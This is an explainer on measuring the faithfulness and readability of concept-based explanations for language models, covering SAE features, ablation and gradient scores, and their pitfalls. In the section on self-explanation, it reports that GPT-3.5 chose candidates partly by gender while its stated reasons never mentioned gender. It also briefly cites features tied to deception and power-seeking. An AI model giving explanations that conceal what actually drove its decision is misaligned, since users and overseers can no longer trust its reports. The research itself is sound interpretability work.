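# Measuring the faithfulness and readability of concept-based explanations for language models

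## What a concept is inside a language model, and what its explanation should be tested for

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the hidden representation and written h. People cannot tell what a vector means by looking at its numbers. A concept-based explanation claims that a recognisable pattern, such as compass directions or harmful requests, can be located in those numbers. This claim covers every text the model processes, whereas older attribution methods score how much each input word mattered for one particular answer.

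Researchers hope to use such explanations to check what a model is computing, and perhaps to change it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report finding patterns related to deception, sycophancy and power-seeking inside a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and altering the model's output by manipulating them. They also acknowledge in the abstract that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether what they found captures the model's own computations. Such methods would need to start from a definition of a concept, and researchers have looked for concepts in several places.

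### Neurons, SAE features and trained directions

The obvious candidate for a concept is a neuron, a single coordinate of the vector inside a layer. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small one-layer model in which a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examines. A network may represent more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons, so that any one neuron takes part in many patterns.

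If concepts are combinations of neurons, or equivalently directions in the space of h, researchers can search for those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network trained on the language model's hidden representations. Its encoder turns h into a long list of activations, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions, one for each activation above zero. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt vector and the total activation, so the SAE learns to represent each token with few entries. Each entry is an SAE feature, with an encoder direction that detects it and a decoder direction that adds it to the rebuilt vector. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token. One feature responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

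SAE features can pick out patterns that no single neuron isolates. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for which 81% of the activating tokens are Arabic script, though Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in their training data. The neuron most correlated with that feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part.

Neurons and SAE features come without names, so someone has to work out afterwards what they stand for. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a named concept instead. In their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), an analyst picks a concept, such as stripes, and collects photographs of striped things along with random photographs. The analyst then records the activations that both sets produce in one layer and trains a linear classifier to tell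 them apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction. The analyst can then test whether moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the network's score for "zebra". The same method works on text, for example with harmful questions in place of the striped photographs and random passages in place of the random photographs.

### One definition for all of them

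*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines every concept as a "virtual neuron", an activation function a(h) that takes a hidden representation and returns one real number. A positive number means that the concept is active.

| Kind of concept | Activation function a(h) | Where the direction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | oᵢᵀh | oᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, which picks out the i-th coordinate |
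| TCAV | vᵀh + b | A linear classifier trained on labelled examples |
| SAE feature | ReLU(vᵀh + b) | The encoder of an SAE, trained without labels |

The dot product vᵀh multiplies the matching coordinates of v and h and adds the results. The number b shifts the threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. In a toy representation h = (2, −1, 3), the second neuron has the value −1 and is inactive. The direction v = (1, 1, 0) gives vᵀh = 1. With b = −0.5, a TCAV concept and an SAE feature on that direction both have the value 0.5. With b = −2, the TCAV concept falls to −1 and the SAE feature to 0. The two formulas give different values only below the threshold, and the main difference between the methods is how they find v.

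Any test that needs only a(h) therefore applies to all of these methods. The function does not have to be linear, and Li and colleagues fit several methods for image models into the same scheme.

The definition also has gaps. It uses the representation of one token at one layer. Layers mix information between tokens, so h can carry a good deal about the preceding text, but a(h) cannot capture a pattern that exists only in how representations change over a passage. A single number also cannot give a position in a plane or on a curved surface. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) list work that looks for subspaces, manifolds and temporal structure for similar reasons. They also warn that a model may spread one concept over several features. For example, in a random sample, the Arabic feature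 failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Someone who watched only the first feature's activation function would have recorded no Arabic there. For an SAE feature, a(h) also contains the encoder direction but omits the decoder direction, which writes the feature back into the representation.

A more basic limitation is that every vector v yields an activation function and so meets the definition, even a vector drawn at random. Kim and colleagues found that a classifier trained on a random set of images still produces a direction, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times against fresh random examples, and kept a concept only if its scores were consistent. Meeting the definition is therefore no evidence that a concept matters to the model or means anything to a person, and these two properties need separate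 tests.

### Faithfulness and readability

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Readability is how easily a person can understand the concept from the patterns tied to it. Li and colleagues chose these two properties after surveying existing evaluation measures. They score faithfulness by perturbing the concept and measuring how much the model's output changes, and they score readability by measuring the similarity in meaning among the tokens that activate the concept most.

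A concept can be readable without being faithful. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which one component of a direction correlated with a concept but had no connection to the model's output. A reader would see a clear theme in the passages that most activate such a component, but deleting it would not change the model's answers.

SAEs can fail in this way because they train only on hidden representations, with no information about what later layers do with them. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix in their trained model, which removed the structure it had gained in training, and fitting an SAE to the scrambled network. Many of the resulting features were still extremely readable, firing on a single word such as "file" or "nature", so some readability comes from the text rather than from training. The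 remaining features made little sense to them, and they concluded that training does add structure beyond what is in the data.

A small calculation in the same work gives the reverse case, faithful but unreadable. Suppose four equally common patterns, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. Without the neuron, the model would guess among four tokens, for an average loss of ln 4, about 1.4. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for both A and B, which halves the model's loss even though the examples that activate it have nothing in common. Real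 neurons can look just as opaque. In the sample of Li and colleagues, the tokens that most activate one of the top-ranked neurons include "gap", "als", "going", "3", "mit" and "maybe".

An explanation needs to be both faithful and readable for people to rely on it. A faithful concept is useless if nobody understands it, but a readable concept that the model doesn't use is worse, because people are likely to trust it.

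### The concept, its label and what the model says about itself

Much confusion comes from treating a feature's activation function and its label as the same thing. The label "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is based on the text where the feature is most active, but a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The Arabic feature shows a similar pattern. Where its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are in Arabic script, compared with 25% where it is barely active. A label like this is a fair summary of the strong activations, which probably matter more to the output, but a poor summary of the whole function.

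A concept can also be more coherent than its label. Li and colleagues describe a concept that responded to LaTeX, the typesetting language. GPT-4, which had seen only a few examples, labeled it as mathematical symbols and markup and missed the rest. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis that has to predict where the feature will fire on unseen text, including text that resembles the intended pattern but lacks it. When a label does badly on such a test, the problem may be the concept itself or the way it was described.

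A model's own account of its reasoning is a separate matter. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits and skills, and often age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time, and again did not mention gender.

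Papers in this literature use "concept" and "faithfulness" to mean different things. For Matton and colleagues, a concept is a variable in the question, such as the candidates' ages, and faithfulness is the correlation between how much each variable affects the answer and how often the explanations imply that it did. Their measure uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not h. A model that scores badly on it could still contain a gender direction that is faithful in Li and colleagues' sense, and probably would.

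### Why case studies and human raters run out

Most early evidence for concept-based explanations came from worked examples. Bricken and colleagues describe the features in their detailed investigations as "cherry-picked" for ease of analysis. Templeton and colleagues say that they selected their four opening examples for their straightforward interpretations and that the four do not represent the rest. Such examples show that good features exist, but comparing methods requires knowing how good the typical feature is.

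The natural remedy is to have people rate a wider sample. In a classic version for an image classifier, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, 2019) showed 30 people six image segments at a time and asked them to find the one that did not belong. Participants were right 99% of the time for concepts the method had discovered and 97% of the time for concepts humans had labelled by hand. These results favour the method, but the scores are too close to 100% to distinguish a good concept from a better one. The test also covered only 15 discovered concepts. According to Li and colleagues, this kind of protocol can handle fewer than 20 samples per concept, which is little evidence about a function defined on every token a model might process.

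Newer user studies are not much larger. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), 42 participants rated text concepts based on three top-activating examples of each. The user study in *ConEx* (2026), which was on images, used 15 examples from three methods, with ten samples per concept.

Showing people only the top examples saves work, but it makes concepts look clearer than they are, since many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning at the top of their activation range. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled from the full range and had a blinded annotator, one of the authors, score each interval separately. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. They still trusted human judgement more than any other metric they had,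 but the work involved limited them to 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, in a model whose main SAE had 4,096 features.

Human evaluation takes too long to cover every concept in larger models. Li and colleagues gave raters up to five minutes per concept. At five minutes each, one person would need nearly 500 working years to get through the features of Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, even after skipping the 65% that never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. More funding would not solve the long-standing problems with standardisation and reproducibility that Li and colleagues point to in human evaluation. For example, raters in the protocols above pick the odd one out, give a rating from 1 to 5, or, in *ConEx*, choose a match from five candidates, so the results cannot be compared directly.

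Automatic scores avoid the cost, but they need checking before anyone relies on them. Researchers first define the concept as an activation function, so that everyone scores the same object, and then score it for faithfulness and readability. Next they test whether each score gives the same result when repeated and whether it measures the intended property. It makes sense to compare neurons, SAE features and TCAV directions only after these tests, because a ranking from an untested score may reflect noise or a different property.

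## Computing a faithfulness score by perturbing the concept

To turn the effect of a perturbation into a faithfulness score, Li and colleagues average the change in output over the tokens of a text x:

γ(a, ξ, δ) = (1/|x|) Σₜ δ(yₜ, yₜ′), where yₜ = g(hₜ) and yₜ′ = g(ξ(hₜ, a))

Here g is everything the model computes after the chosen layer, and |x| is the number of tokens. The function ξ perturbs hₜ, the activation function a determines what ξ changes, and δ measures the difference between the outputs before and after the perturbation. Anyone who uses the formula has to choose a perturbation, a measure of the output difference and a way of weighting the tokens.

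A toy model shows how much these choices matter. Its hidden representation has two coordinates, and its vocabulary has three tokens. At one position, the representation is h = (2, 1). The concept's direction is v = (3, 4), so vᵀh = 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. The later layers output the logits (h₁, h₂, 0), which are raw scores for the three tokens. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Here the logits (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts the first token.

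### Nudging a concept or removing it

Li and colleagues treat the perturbation as an optimisation problem, which has an exact solution when the activation function is linear. One of their perturbations, ε-addition, is a step of small length ε in whichever direction raises the activation most. If a(h) = vᵀh, a step u changes the activation by vᵀu, which equals |v||u| cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and v. With the length of u fixed at ε, this is largest when θ is zero, so the step points along v:

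h′ = h + (ε/|v|) v

In the toy model, |v| is 5. A step of length 0.1 gives h′ = (2.06, 1.08), and the activation rises from 10 to 10.5.

The score uses the limit of the output difference divided by ε as ε goes to zero, since the difference alone would also go to zero. This limit is the slope of the output along v. It equals the dot product of v/|v| with the gradient (the vector of slopes for each coordinate of h), which is why the names of these scores begin with GRAD.

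The division by |v| is easy to miss. Li and colleagues include it in their appendix, but their main text writes the step as h + εv, which makes the slope |v| times as large. The first token's logit has the gradient (1, 0), so its slope is 0.6 along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) and 3 along v itself. An SAE feature with the encoder direction (30, 40) and a bias ten times as large would fire in exactly the same places but score 30 instead of 3. Neurons have directions of length 1, but encoder directions and trained classifiers can have any length, so unnormalised gradients partly reflect the vectors' lengths. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the gradient score for a class logit, defined it with a unit vector. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, likewise set every direction to unit length before comparing them.

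The other perturbation, ablation, brings the activation to zero. Replacing h with a vector of zeros would do that, but it would also erase everything else in h. Li and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that works, which means minimising |h′ − h|² subject to vᵀh′ = 0. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier λ and find where the derivative with respect to h′ is zero:

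2(h′ − h) + λv = 0, so h′ = h − (λ/2)v

Putting this h′ into the constraint gives vᵀh − (λ/2)vᵀv = 0, so λ/2 = vᵀh/vᵀv, and the solution is

h′ = h − (vᵀh/vᵀv) v

Geometrically, this projects h perpendicularly onto the plane where the activation is zero. In the toy model, the fraction is 10/25 = 0.4, so h′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The activation is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The vector has moved a distance of 2, compared with about 2.24 if every component had been set to zero. Ablation does not require normalising v, because rescaling v leaves h′ unchanged.

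For an SAE feature, with activation ReLU(vᵀh + b), there are two cases. If vᵀh + b is zero or less, the feature is already inactive and h stays as it is. Otherwise the same derivation, with vᵀh′ + b = 0 as the constraint, gives

h′ = h − ((vᵀh + b)/vᵀv) v

With b = −5, the activation is 5, and h′ = (2, 1) − 0.2 × (3, 4) = (1.4, 0.2). The change is half as large as before because the feature counts as absent once vᵀh drops to 5.

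A TCAV concept has a bias but no ReLU, so its activation vᵀh + b can be negative, and "removal" is a slightly odd term for setting it to zero. Doing so moves h onto the classifier's boundary from either side. On tokens where the activation is negative, ablation therefore makes the concept more active.

Targets other than zero are also sensible, and zero may lie outside the range that later layers normally receive. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) also describes mean-ablation, which sets an SAE feature's activation to a fixed reference value, such as its average on other text. The equivalent for a linear concept is to replace vᵀh in the fraction with vᵀh − r, where r is the reference value.

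### Measuring the change in output

Suppose the text continues with the second token, so the model's top prediction is wrong. Ablating the linear concept changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (0.8, −0.6, 0) and the probabilities from (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) to (0.59, 0.15, 0.26). Li and colleagues turn such a change into a number in three ways, one of which has two versions. Each score's name combines the perturbation (GRAD or ABL) with the output measure.

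| Output measure | Definition | ABL | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Training loss before minus training loss after | −0.52 | 0.21 |
| Div | KL divergence between the two output distributions | 0.11 | 0 |
| PClass | Logit of the predicted token, after minus before | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| TClass | Logit of the true token, after minus before | −1.6 | 0.8 |

The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true token. It rises from 1.41 to 1.93 under ablation, which gives the −0.52. KL divergence compares whole distributions. For each token, the old probability is multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one, and the results are added up. The three tokens contribute 0.080, 0.127 and −0.097, for a total of 0.11.

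Loss is measured as old minus new and the logit measures as new minus old, so all three are positive when the perturbation helps the token. Adding a concept that supports the prediction helps and removing it hurts, so the concept gets a positive score under GRAD and a negative one under ABL. Sorting both lists from high to low would put it near the top of the GRAD list and near the bottom of the ABL list. Flipping the sign of the ABL scores fixes this. Taking absolute values would too, but it would hide the concepts that work against the right answer. For example, when Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ablated one SAE feature, the probability of "Turkish" rose from 0.349 to 0.403. Ablating another feature, which a statistical ranking had put first for the task, moved h four times as far but barely changed the probability.

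A change in one logit can also be misleading, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In the toy model, the first token's logit falls by 1.2, but its probability falls only from 0.67 to 0.59 because the second token's logit falls further. Adding the same constant to every logit would change PClass and TClass without changing the model's output. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the log-probability of the answer.

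Tokens other than PClass and TClass are also reasonable choices. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, follow the token that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. They ablated features with a coherent set of promoted tokens in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sampling up to 100 features in each of 16 layers. Depending on the layer, the median change in that token's logit was 0.8 to 7.1, and the median KL divergence was 0.02 to 0.38. For comparison features without a coherent set, which fired at the same position and had decoder directions of similar length, the medians were at most 0.13 and 0.005. These are effects on the prompt where each feature is most active, so they are probably close to the largest a single feature has.

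### Why there is no GRAD-Div

Two perturbations and four output measures make eight possible scores, but Li and colleagues use only seven. They dropped GRAD-Div because each gradient calculation covers only one output number, and repeating it for every token in the vocabulary would be too slow.

That is a strange reason, since KL divergence is already a single number. The bigger problem is that its gradient is zero for every concept, so a faster implementation of GRAD-Div would still have produced only zeros. The divergence between a distribution and itself is zero, and no divergence can be negative, so the unperturbed h is at a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which studies how input tokens influence predictions, includes a derivation of this result.

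The curvature of the KL divergence near a step of zero differs between concepts. According to Shafran and Geva, a step of length α along a unit direction v gives a KL divergence of roughly (α²/2)vᵀGv, where vᵀGv is the variance of the logit changes per unit step, with each token weighted by its probability. In the toy model, a unit step changes the logits by 0.6, 0.8 and 0, which have a variance of about 0.042. The divergence is therefore about 0.021α², or 0.0002 at α = 0.1. Dividing by α gives 0.002, and this ratio shrinks as α does.

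This curvature could serve as a gradient-style version of Div. Shafran and Geva compared predicted and observed divergences along 64 random directions, at 14 step sizes, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found close agreement. In the toy model, the formula is less accurate for the full ablation step, where it gives 0.084 instead of 0.11.

### Weighting the tokens

The general formula counts every token equally, but Li and colleagues weight each token by the concept's activation when they compute their scores. They reason that text on which a concept is strongly active is more informative about that concept.

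Suppose we compute the SAE feature with b = −5 on three input tokens, with h = (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its activations are 5, 2 and 0, and ablating the feature changes the first vocabulary token's logit by −0.6, −0.24 and 0. The plain average of these changes is −0.28, and the average weighted by activation is (5 × −0.6 + 2 × −0.24)/7, or about −0.50.

The gap is much wider for rare concepts. For example, in Bricken and colleagues' training data, a plain average would divide the effect of a feature that fires only on Arabic script by several hundred. The plain average may still be the right measure of how much the feature matters to the model's performance on ordinary text. The weighted average is better for testing whether the model uses the feature when it is present, though it mostly describes the feature's strong activations.

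Under ablation, however, the weighting counts activation twice. Ablation moves h a distance equal to the activation divided by |v|, so a strongly active token gets both a larger edit and a larger weight. If the output responds linearly, doubling the activation quadruples the token's contribution to the weighted sum. GRAD always moves h the same distance, so activation counts only once. A linear concept can also have negative activations, which make poor weights. A simple solution is to set them to zero.

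Multiplying the average activation by the average gradient saves time, but the result can be far from the true average of their products. For example, a feature might have an activation of 10 on one token in ten, where the output's slope along the feature's direction is 1, and be inactive on the other nine, where the slope is 0. The average activation is 1 and the average slope is 0.1, so their product is 0.1, while the true average of the products is 1. Guo and colleagues split the estimated effect of an ablation into the product of the averages and a covariance between activation and slope, and found that the covariance was the larger part for a substantial share of the SAE features they selected.

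Any average can also hide variation between contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE feature in many contexts and studied the distribution of the resulting logit changes. They report that a feature can be interpretable and affect the output without shifting it in a stable direction. If a feature raises a token's logit by 1 in half of its contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, these effects cancel in its average PClass or TClass score, but they would not cancel in its average KL divergence.

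The formula pairs each hₜ with a single output distribution, but later tokens can also use hₜ through attention, so part of a concept's effect may appear later in the text. Guo and colleagues have evidence that this is common. In about a third of the cases they examined on GPT-2 and two Gemma models, an SAE feature had an estimated effect on the answer even though a linear probe of the final token's representation predicted almost none. Nearly all of these features were inactive on the final token. Shafran and Geva account for such effects by summing the changes over several later positions.

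### Encoder direction or decoder direction

Li and colleagues define ablating an SAE feature as moving h along the encoder direction, because that is the v in their activation function. Most researchers, including Liu and Deng as well as Guo and colleagues, instead set the feature's activation z to 0 and decode again, leaving the other features and the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. This subtracts zd from h, where d is the decoder direction.

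The two operations can differ because v and d often point in different directions. Liu and Deng measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the SAEs they studied for Gemma-2-9B, the average was about 0.8 for most layers and about 0.55 for early ones. It was considerably lower for Llama-3.1-8B.

The difference can be large even at a similarity of 0.8. For example, the decoder direction d = (0.24, 0.07) has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 with v. If the toy feature with b = −5 has this decoder direction, setting its activation of 5 to zero subtracts (1.2, 0.35) from h.

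| | Along the encoder direction | Subtracting the decoder contribution |
|---|---|---|
| New representation h′ | (1.4, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.65) |
| Distance moved | 1 | 1.25 |
| Probability of the first token (0.67 before) | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Both edits leave the feature inactive and have similar lengths, but the KL divergence is nearly five times as large for the decoder edit. The encoder direction lowers the logits of the first two tokens by similar amounts, so their relative probabilities hardly change, while the decoder direction mainly lowers the logit of the first. With other numbers, the encoder edit could just as easily have the larger effect.

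Subtracting zd brings the activation function to zero here because vᵀd = 1. In general, the subtraction changes vᵀh + b from z to z(1 − vᵀd), so if vᵀd were 0.5, the feature would still be half as active as before.

The main argument for the encoder version is that the same rule covers neurons, TCAV concepts and SAE features, while the decoder version can't be used for TCAV concepts because they have no decoder. The encoder version also makes the smallest edit that removes the concept by its own definition. The decoder version is a better test of what an SAE feature contributes, because the SAE adds the decoder direction to its reconstruction when the feature fires, so it is probably more informative for someone who wants to know what a particular feature does. Published ablation scores for SAE features are comparable only if they use the same version.

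### What speaks for each choice

The best argument for gradients is that they take less computation than ablation. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the slope at every token in a text, and a dot product then turns the slopes into a score for each concept. Ablation requires running the later layers again for every concept, which takes a lot of computation for an SAE with thousands or millions of features, even if one skips the tokens where a feature is inactive.

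The argument for ablation is that it measures the effect of a real change, while a gradient only extrapolates from a tiny one. If the first token were the true one in the toy example, ablating the linear concept would raise the loss by 0.12, but the gradient estimate is 0.01. The estimate is too low because at h = (2, 1), lowering the first token's logit raises the loss almost exactly as much as lowering the second's reduces it, and these effects no longer balance further along the path.

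Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied this kind of error in gradient estimates of the effect of replacing one activation with another. They found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change. The curvature responsible for the error was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature at the edited component and almost uncorrelated with it, so a correction based on the component alone does not help. They propose calculating the second-order term through the whole network, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, and distrusting the gradient estimate wherever that term is about as large or larger. In the toy example, the term is 0.084, about eight times the gradient estimate. Adding it to the estimate gives 0.094, much closer to the true value of 0.12.

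For SAE features, gradients seem good enough for a first pass. Guo and colleagues found that, across four models, the gradient predicted the right sign for 91% to 97% of the ablations that had any effect. It also tracked the effect of small steps along the decoder direction very closely, but when the steps were five times the feature's maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half for most features. A reasonable compromise is to screen all concepts with gradients and ablate the ones that matter for the conclusion.

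GRAD measures whether more of a concept would change the output, while ABL measures whether the amount already present makes a difference. Without activation weights, GRAD can therefore give a high score to a concept that never appears in the text. Kim and colleagues' original TCAV score is coarser than either because it is only the share of a class's examples on which the slope is positive. A concept with a tiny positive slope on every example gets the maximum score of 1. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of the slope instead, as Li and colleagues do.

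KL divergence is the safest output measure when nobody knows in advance which tokens a concept affects, but it cannot show whether the concept helped or hurt. PClass measures whether the logit of the model's top prediction rises or falls, and TClass does the same for the correct token, so the two coincide when the top prediction is correct. PClass needs no reference text, so it also works on text the model generates, while TClass shows whether the concept supports the right answer. Loss is the closest to the training objective and, unlike a single logit, takes competing tokens into account. However, it depends heavily on which token comes next, and GRAD-Loss in particular gave inconsistent results across subsets of the data.

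## When a perturbation score misleads, and how to check it

A perturbation score can be wrong even when every step of the calculation is correct. It may be too high because the edit damages the model in ways unrelated to the concept, or because the effect attributed to the concept's direction comes from another direction. It may be too low because later layers compensate for what the edit removed.

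### Replacement values the model never meets

Ablation replaces one value with another, and the new value can itself disrupt the model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, the loss of the information that the original value carried, from spoofing, the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, or conflict with the rest of the representation in a way that never happened in training. Only the effect of deletion is evidence that the model uses what the ablation removed.

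The usual replacements are zero, the mean over a set of inputs, and a value resampled from another input. None depends on the current input, so all three delete the same information, and any difference between their scores comes from spoofing. Li and Janson add optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the model's output closest to the original on average. No replacement that ignores the input can change the output less, because the expected change from a random replacement is an average of the changes from constants, which can't be smaller than the change from the best constant.

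Suppose a concept's activation is 1, 2 or 6 on three equally common inputs, and the output changes by as much as the activation does. The second column of the table shows the average change under each method. The other columns show Li and Janson's results for GPT-2-small.

| Replacement | Average change in the example | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this one's (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
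|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean (3 in the example) | 2.0 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled value | 2.2 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant (2 in the example) | 1.7 | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP blocks on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, spoofing accounted for almost 90% of the effect of zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation, the benchmark in the last column, replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This keeps most of the context consistent, but someone has to write a suitable matching prompt for each one.

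The problem is probably smaller for SAE features than for these components, since a feature is zero on most tokens, whereas a neuron or a TCAV concept may rarely come near zero. A simple check is to repeat the ablation with the mean and with several resampled values. If a concept drops far down the ranking, its score depended on the replacement value.

Optimal ablation gives a better estimate of the effect of deleting a concept, but it needs a separate optimisation for every concept, which is slow for a large SAE. Like mean ablation, it also gives a score of zero to a concept that is equally active on every test input, even if the model relies on that concept, because the replacement equals the value already there.

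### Later layers that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family responds to ablation. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much a layer's output adds to the predicted token's logit when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

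Later layers partly undid the ablation. Ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less after the layer promoting that token was ablated. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer added 2 to the logit, ablating it would lower the final logit by only about 0.6.

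A toy model from the same work shows that a low total effect can have two explanations. The model's output is x + f, where x is the component under test and f is a later layer's response to it.

| | Intact model | After removing x |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Erasure | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both cases. Under self-repair, a score of zero is misleading because the intact model does rely on x but has a backup. Under erasure, a score of zero fairly describes x's effect on the output because the later layer always cancels x. The direct effect is 2 in both cases, but the later layer's contribution in the intact model differs, so it is worth recording later contributions both with and without the ablation. Switching from ABL to GRAD does not solve the problem, because the gradient passes through the same later layers and includes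 any compensation that starts with a small change.

McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers and left open whether single features show the same effect. More recent work suggests that some of the cancelling happens even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the representation in intact models, over roughly 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this.

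Patrawala and colleagues then rescaled one layer's contribution before the next layer received it. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it could make the next layer add something similar, most clearly in early layers. They warn, however, that such extreme edits put the model in states that do not occur in normal use.

The reversal also occurs only along some directions. Among the directions in which a layer writes most strongly, some draw a response of about −1 from the next layer, which cancels a unit step, and others draw a response of about 0.5, which increases the step to 1.5. A concept's score can therefore depend heavily on whether the researcher edits before or after a layer. Researchers can check for this with little compute by measuring how much of the edit remains one layer later.

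### Directions that borrow their effect

The simplest way for an unused concept to get a high score is by overlapping with another direction. Suppose the output depends only on the direction u = (1, 0), and a concept has the direction v = (0.8, 0.6). The slope of the output along v is 0.8, all of it due to the overlap with u. Subtracting v's projection onto u leaves (0, 0.6), along which the slope is zero. Subtracting u's projection onto v instead leaves (0.36, −0.48), along which the slope is still 0.6 per unit length. So only u has an effect of its own. An SAE with millions of features in a space of a few thousand dimensions must have overlapping features, so it makes sense to run this test against the features most similar to the one in question.

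Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how subspace patching can mislead. In this method, a researcher runs the model on prompt B but replaces the part of the activation along a direction v with its value from prompt A. The output can change to match prompt A even if v does not carry the difference between the prompts.

Suppose the activation is (2, 0) on prompt A and (−2, 0) on prompt B. Later layers ignore the first coordinate and output the second. The first coordinate is causally disconnected, since it differs between the prompts but cannot affect the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is the same on both prompts. Patching either coordinate alone leaves the output at 0. But patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 moves prompt B's activation to (0, 2) and the output to 2. The direction v correlates with the concept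 through the first coordinate and affects the output through the second.

Li and colleagues' scores, ABL and GRAD, can fail in the same way. Ablating v on prompt A moves the activation to (1, −1) and the output to −1, and the slope along v is about 0.7. Both scores would therefore show an effect for a concept that plays no part in the model's normal computation.

Makelov and colleagues report such a direction in GPT-2, on the same kind of name-completion task that Li and Janson used. They used gradient descent to search an MLP layer for a direction that would change the model's answer. The one they found seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer contributed very little. They report a similar result for factual recall. To test v, they discard the part that the layer's output matrix maps to zero and patch again with the rest. In the two-coordinate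 example, this leaves only the dormant coordinate, and the effect disappears.

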